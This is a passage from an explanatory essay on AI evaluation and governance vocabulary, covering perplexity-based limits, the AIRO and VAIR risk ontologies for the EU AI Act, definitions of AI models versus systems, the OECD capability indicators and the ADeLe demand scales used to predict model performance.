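A model's loss is even less directly related to how dangerous it is. O'Shei points out that nobody can predict from perplexity what an AI agent will do when it gets a key to an online service. That depends on its later training, its tools and the person giving it instructions. Two models with a loss of 0.76 could pose very different risks if one can send money and the other can only chat.

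A limit can work even if each step on the scale doesn't add the same amount of danger, as long as models beyond the limit are reliably more dangerous than models before it. Officials can ban lorries above a certain weight from a bridge without knowing exactly how much damage each extra tonne does, though they need to know roughly what the bridge can bear. But Cornelißen cites work by Google DeepMind researchers showing that a model with lower perplexity isn't always the better one, so perplexity doesn't always put models in the right order.

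Setting a series of limits is harder, because choosing their spacing requires some idea of what abilities a model will gain at each step. If developers space the limits 0.08 apart, a model might gain one new ability between the first and second limits and ten between the second and third. Without a theory that predicts these gains, it is safer to keep the steps small and test a model thoroughly at each one before training it further. The agreement would then depend as much on those tests as on perplexity, and its members would have to agree on what to test for.

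## Building shared vocabularies and scales

Companies that want to agree on limits for AI and researchers who want to compare results need to use terms the same way. Suppose two laboratories each publish a "reasoning" score, but one counts correct answers to new puzzles and the other counts only answers that stay correct after it rewords the puzzles. A reader who compares the scores would unknowingly be comparing different abilities. Several groups are building shared vocabularies and scales to prevent such mistakes. These can settle many disagreements about wording and some about measurement, but people still have to choose which abilities matter and how much of each is enough.

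### From glossary to ontology

A shared vocabulary can take several forms:

| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Terms and definitions | "Logical reasoning" means applying rules to premises |
| Taxonomy | Terms sorted into kinds | Logical reasoning is a kind of reasoning |
| Graded scale | Ordered levels of one quality | This puzzle needs level 4 logical reasoning |
| Ontology | Kinds of things and the relations between them | This benchmark measures logical reasoning, and this model took it with a calculator |

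A glossary is enough for someone who only wants to understand a report. An ontology also records how things are related, so a computer can combine the facts in it. For example, if an ontology records that logical reasoning is a kind of reasoning and that a certain benchmark measures logical reasoning, a search for reasoning benchmarks will find the benchmark even if nobody gave it the broader label.

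An ontology can also separate rival meanings of a term. It could list reasoning judged by results, by robustness and by mechanism as three concepts, and a laboratory would have to pick one when it entered a score. People could still disagree about which of the three to call reasoning, but they would know which scores they could compare.

### An ontology for the AI Act

Golpayegani and colleagues built two linked ontologies for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. They began with "competency questions", which a finished ontology must be able to answer. Theirs covered whether a use of AI is high-risk under the Act, what the system is meant to do, what its provider must document, and what goes into the EU's public database.

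They then chose the classes (kinds of things, such as "AI system" or "risk") and the relations between them. They used the Act's definitions where it had them, took most of the others from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and recorded the source of each one.

The two sources sometimes conflict. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good. If a hospital's new scheduling software might save more money than expected, that possibility is a risk under ISO's definition but not under the Act's. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote a third definition, limited to potential harm, and separated consequences for an organisation's objectives from impacts on people.

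One of their examples is Proctify, an imaginary program that watches students through their webcams during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. Part of its entry looks like this in plain words:

| Relation | Entry for Proctify |
|---|---|
| Domain | Education |
| Purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during a test |
| Capability | Facial recognition |
| User | Instructor |
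| Person affected | Student |
| Risk | Inaccuracy for people with darker skin |
| Control | Bias testing |

The first five entries are the ones needed to decide whether a system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Proctify probably is. Software can compare them with the list and use the rest of the entry to draft the documents the Act requires.

The team tested the ontologies against the competency questions and ran programs to detect contradictions and common design faults. They also described two real systems: Uber's facial-recognition check on its drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence. In a separate study, researchers at Nokia Bell Labs checked the five-part test for high-risk uses with AI practitioners and compliance experts.

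Much of the work was revision, because EU institutions published seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024. The main concepts hardly changed, but the specific examples under them did. The team therefore split its work into a small core of 56 classes, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), and a longer Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) with 402, including 118 purposes an AI system might have. The team can now add a purpose without changing the core.

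By July 2026, 111 studies had cited the two ontologies, excluding ten duplicates in the team's count. Most cited them only as background or related work, but 22 reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR. IBM Research used AIRO in its catalogue of AI risks, and Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five-part test. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, merged both ontologies into its Data Privacy Vocabulary.

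A company and a regulator that use AIRO can mean the same thing by "purpose" or "risk". The ontology can store a measurement, such as how many of Proctify's alarms are correct, but people still have to decide how many false accusations a university should tolerate. AIRO leaves out the separate risk rules for general-purpose models, the models to which the Act's terms are hardest to apply.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

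The AI Act puts different duties on providers of AI models and of AI systems, although the boundary between the two is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. It traced most of the official definitions to a few OECD documents and, through them, to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

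In the OECD's 2019 account, a model represents the world outside the system, and a separate "operational logic" turns inputs into outputs. In a self-driving car, the model might predict where a cyclist is heading, and the operational logic would apply the brakes. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and put the model where the operational logic had been, but still defined a model as a representation. By 2024, according to Sun and colleagues, a single OECD document contained five descriptions of a model, some of which conflicted.

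ISO's main standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 from 2022, calls an AI system "an engineered system" and a model a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its definition of an AI system from those of the OECD and ISO. The final AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's newer wording. The Act defines general-purpose AI models but doesn't clearly define an AI model, so AIRO takes its definition of an AI model from an ISO report.

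The word "representation" fits a modern chatbot badly. Developers train a language model on a huge body of text and then adjust it to be polite and helpful. As Sun and colleagues point out, the adjusted model represents the original text less accurately, since much of that text is rude, but nobody thinks it has become less of a model. They propose calling a model the part that makes inferences at the core of a system. For today's neural networks, that means the trained parameters and their architecture. The system also includes an interface with the outside world and any other components:

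| Item | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Model |
| Standing instructions from the company | Rest of the system |
| Database that the model consults | Rest of the system |
| User's question | Neither |
| Intermediate results of a calculation | Neither |

This distinction can determine who has to fix a problem. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train its model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures for users. The disclosures changed the system, but the model's parameters could still contain personal data from training.

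A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developers of the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. This reasoning requires a court to distinguish an app's components from the model underneath.

Clearer terms would remove a disagreement about wording but would not settle whether a model's developer should share the blame when someone builds a harmful app with it, which is a question of value. The OECD says its own definition deliberately leaves liability aside. The proposed definitions have no official standing, and the practical versions cover only neural networks. Sun and colleagues want regulators to keep the broader definitions as a guide for rewriting the practical ones when the technology changes.

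### Describing a test

A shared name for a capability is of limited use if two reports describe the test differently. Carro and colleagues offer a framework for describing any evaluation of an AI capability. It has seven main elements: the target, the task, the subject, the inputs, the method for judging outputs, the measurement and the analysis of results. They reuse terms that evaluators already know and don't prescribe an order of steps or a way to run the test.

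Some of the distinctions are useful because people often blur them. An annotator labels the test questions before the system sees them, while an evaluator judges the answers afterwards. A criterion is the quality a tester cares about, such as fluency, and a metric is the formula used to measure it. A tester who confuses the two can no longer ask whether the metric measures the criterion well.

The framework also separates the identity of the system from the conditions under which it runs. That would have helped readers of GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games:

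| Element | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Learning unfamiliar games | Same |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | Same |
| Conditions | Kept only the notes it wrote | Kept its reasoning and condensed older material |
| Metric | Human actions divided by Astra's, squared | Same |
| Baseline | Median of the people who finished each level | Same |
| Result | 62.7% | 98.6% |

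Only the conditions differ, so they cause the gap between the scores. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, these are two systems that contain the same model.

A form like this removes disagreements about what the testers did. People can still disagree about which conditions are fair, and a completed form can still describe a bad test. Carro and colleagues tried the framework on three papers and proposed an online repository of evaluations searchable by element. A researcher could use it to find, for example, every method others have tried for detecting leaked test questions.

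### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a set of graded scales for people who don't want to interpret benchmark results themselves. The AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each runs from level 1, for capabilities that AI researchers consider solved, to level 5, for AI that matches every aspect of the human ability.

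According to OECD documents, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. For each scale, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly and reliably. They used test results where these existed and their own judgment elsewhere. There are thousands of tests for language but few good ones for creativity and social interaction.

The experts finished their ratings in November 2024. According to the OECD, the best language models were roughly at level 3 for language, while Apple's Siri was at level 2. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog, Aibo, were both at level 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o had better social memory and Aibo had a body and a basic identity. The shared level shows how far each was from human social ability, but not that they fell short in nearly opposite ways.

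The problem-solving scale shows how much depends on what the levels describe:

| Level | Kind of problem, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Structured and fully specified |
| 2 | Stated in the usual terms of a field |
| 3 | Stated in everyday language, like a word problem |
| 4 | Found by the system itself in a complex social setting |
| 5 | Unstructured, socially complex and spread over several fields |

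Read literally, the OECD scale puts a GSM8K school word problem about Tina's cans of soda at level 3. It puts the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians failed to settle for decades, at level 2 because its statement uses standard mathematical terms. The scale also takes expert knowledge into account, so a rater might place the second problem higher. But the levels mainly track how much work it takes to turn a messy situation into a well-defined problem. That suits the OECD's interest in jobs, where finding out what the problem is can be the hardest part, but it makes the scale a poor guide to progress in mathematics.

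The ratings have also become outdated quickly. In 2024 the experts thought language models could read level 3 problems but were brittle, and that the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. Two years later these models were settling famous open questions. The OECD planned a first update for the start of 2026. In the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted early that year, the OECD's team listed keeping the indicators current as one of its two priorities for 2026.

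The team's other priority was to link the indicators to job tasks. The OECD is the clearest user of its own scales. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes a measure that compares AI's levels in the nine areas with the levels each occupation requires. A small gap means AI could technically do much of the occupation's work. If the ratings lag behind the technology, the gaps will look too large.

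The indicators give governments a common description of what each level means. They only partly settle how to measure a system's level, because another panel might rate the same systems differently and, as the OECD admits, some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. An AI without a body could never meet that benchmark, however well it reasoned, because two of the nine scales concern robots. This reflects a choice about which abilities count, and DeepMind chose not to require physical abilities in its grid.

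### Rating questions instead of systems

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate test questions first and then work out a system's abilities from its answers. They wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to "5 or above", with three sample questions per level.

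GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually good enough.

The researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that were at least as demanding on that scale as on any other, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses a 50 per cent success rate. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3.

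Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62 per cent of the science questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, that average would fall below 40 per cent, although the model hadn't changed. Its success rate at each level and its ability score would stay the same. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas the results of factor analysis do. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, points out that factor analysis can't find an ability that every model of a generation has, because it causes no differences between them.

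### From one question to a prediction

Here is one of Zhou and colleagues' sample questions, slightly reworded. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about As and Es? (Nothing does.) They suggest that this might need level 4 logical reasoning and level 0 understanding of other minds. The remaining numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works:

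| Scale | The question's demand | Model A's ability | Model B's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of mathematics and logic | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model A meets two of the demands easily but falls one level short on logical reasoning, so it will probably fail. Its social skills can't make up for that, because the question doesn't need them. Model B meets every demand and will probably succeed. With a logistic curve of slope 1, the chances are

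Model A: 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(4 − 3)) = 27 per cent

Model B: 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(4 − 5)) = 73 per cent

The comparison also explains why Model A is expected to fail, so its developers would know to work on its logic, and a user could give it an easier version of the question.

For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model on that model's past successes and failures. The program combines many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no checks such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. It also accounts for how easy an answer is to guess, since even Model A would sometimes guess right on a question with four options.

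AUROC, the statistic used to measure the predictions, is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks, averaged over the models with more weight on the stronger ones. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones. It also needed 300 hours of training for each model it predicted, while the program needed four seconds.

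These are good results for a method that describes each question with 19 readable numbers. But the drop on new benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models, whose performance people now most want to predict. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but the first version groups everything from level 5 upwards together, so it can't distinguish a hard exam question from an open problem in mathematics.

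The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with those that the questions actually measured. In nine benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common. A benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it had both easy and hard questions for that ability. A logic exam could therefore require logic and still fail this standard, in which case its score might reveal little about how much logic a model can handle.

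The scales therefore help most with disagreements about measurement. The ADeLe Team says the scales can also reconcile people who disagree about whether AI reasons, because "AI can reason, but only up to a point". That should satisfy people who judge reasoning by results, who can then debate where that point is. But it won't satisfy people who think reasoning requires a particular internal process, because a model can reach level 5 by any process that gives the right answers.

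Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small sets of test questions that can replace much larger ones. Some Microsoft researchers helped create the scales, and the company promotes them in *ADeLe*. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

### The risk of freezing a bad concept

An early standard can spread a mistake widely because later standards copy its terms, as happened with "AI model". The OECD's idea of a model as a representation suited the robots and planning programs in a 2009 textbook, but was already an awkward fit when chatbots arrived. By then it had influenced standards in several places, and lawyers now have to apply the resulting terms to systems the drafters didn't have in mind.

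Versioning a vocabulary like software, as is usually suggested, makes it possible to correct mistakes, but people still have to recognise a mistake and agree on the correction. The OECD revised its account twice, and Sun and colleagues think each revision made the boundary less clear.

A scale that changes every year can't show a trend. It helps to separate the parts that should last from those that will soon be out of date, as Golpayegani and colleagues did with AIRO and VAIR. Automatic ratings also make revision easier. If a new rubric changes the meaning of level 4, a program can rate all the old questions again and recalculate earlier models' abilities from their saved answers. Anyone quoting an ability then needs to name the rubric version as well as the harness.

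Waiting for better concepts also has a drawback, because companies have to comply with the AI Act now, and without a shared vocabulary each will define its own terms.

### Human words for machine abilities

The OECD bases its scales on human abilities because these change little over time and jobs require them. This makes sense for measuring how AI might affect work. It is less clear that human categories describe machines well, and the OECD's chapter on creativity acknowledges that machine creativity may eventually need its own dimensions.

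Experts disagree about which categories of human cognition to use when measuring AI. *A Definition of AGI* scores working memory and speed, but Zhou and colleagues left out both because they considered them not very informative about AI.

The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of categories matters less if researchers then test how well those categories predict success. A category that helps predict what a machine will do is useful even if it was made for people, and researchers can drop any that don't. The OECD's levels haven't been tested this way because experts assigned them.

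By that standard, the human categories have done fairly well, but there may be more of them than needed. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set, though the others could still help explain a failure. The 18 named abilities may not correspond to 18 separate mechanisms in a machine, and the list may omit important machine abilities that people have no word for.

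### Who writes the definitions

Whoever writes a vocabulary gains some power over the people who have to use it. A definition can determine which company is responsible for a harmful answer, or which workers a government expects AI to replace. The OECD wants its indicators to become a global reference point, although its members are mostly rich countries. It also chooses what to publish, and its June 2025 release left out a draft scale for consciousness that appears in an OECD technical report. That may well have been prudent, but another body might have included the scale.

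The demand scales have a built-in conflict of interest, since OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions that Zhou and colleagues used to judge OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models. I see little sign that the conflict distorted the results, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable. The simplest safeguard would be to have models from several companies rate the questions and to publish any differences between their ratings.

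Open governance limits this power. The W3C group discussed whether AI belonged in its vocabulary before it accepted the concepts from AIRO and VAIR, and its members had to reach a consensus. Anyone can look up where AIRO's definitions came from, and its licence lets people copy and change it. Zhou and colleagues have also published their rubrics and software. But an open process can still favour those with the time to take part, such as a large company that can afford to send staff to every meeting, over a patients' group that can't. The questions in DAF-AGI's audit, such as who benefits from a definition and who may change it, are worth asking about a vocabulary too.

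Another way to limit the power of any one author is to keep several definitions and record how they relate. *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) presents a small ontology that does this for Australia's AI ethics principles and the EU's ethics guidelines. Accountability is a principle in the Australian framework and a requirement in the EU one. The ontology links the two entries as equivalent, so a search for either finds both, and each keeps its place in its own framework. The ontology is a prototype that outsiders have yet to validate, and Pileggi warns that linking concepts that only partly match can introduce errors.

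Such links would suit disputed terms about AI capability, because groups could share data without first giving up their own definitions of reasoning. They would be less useful in court, where a judge has to pick one definition, unless the parties' contract named the entry and version they had agreed to.
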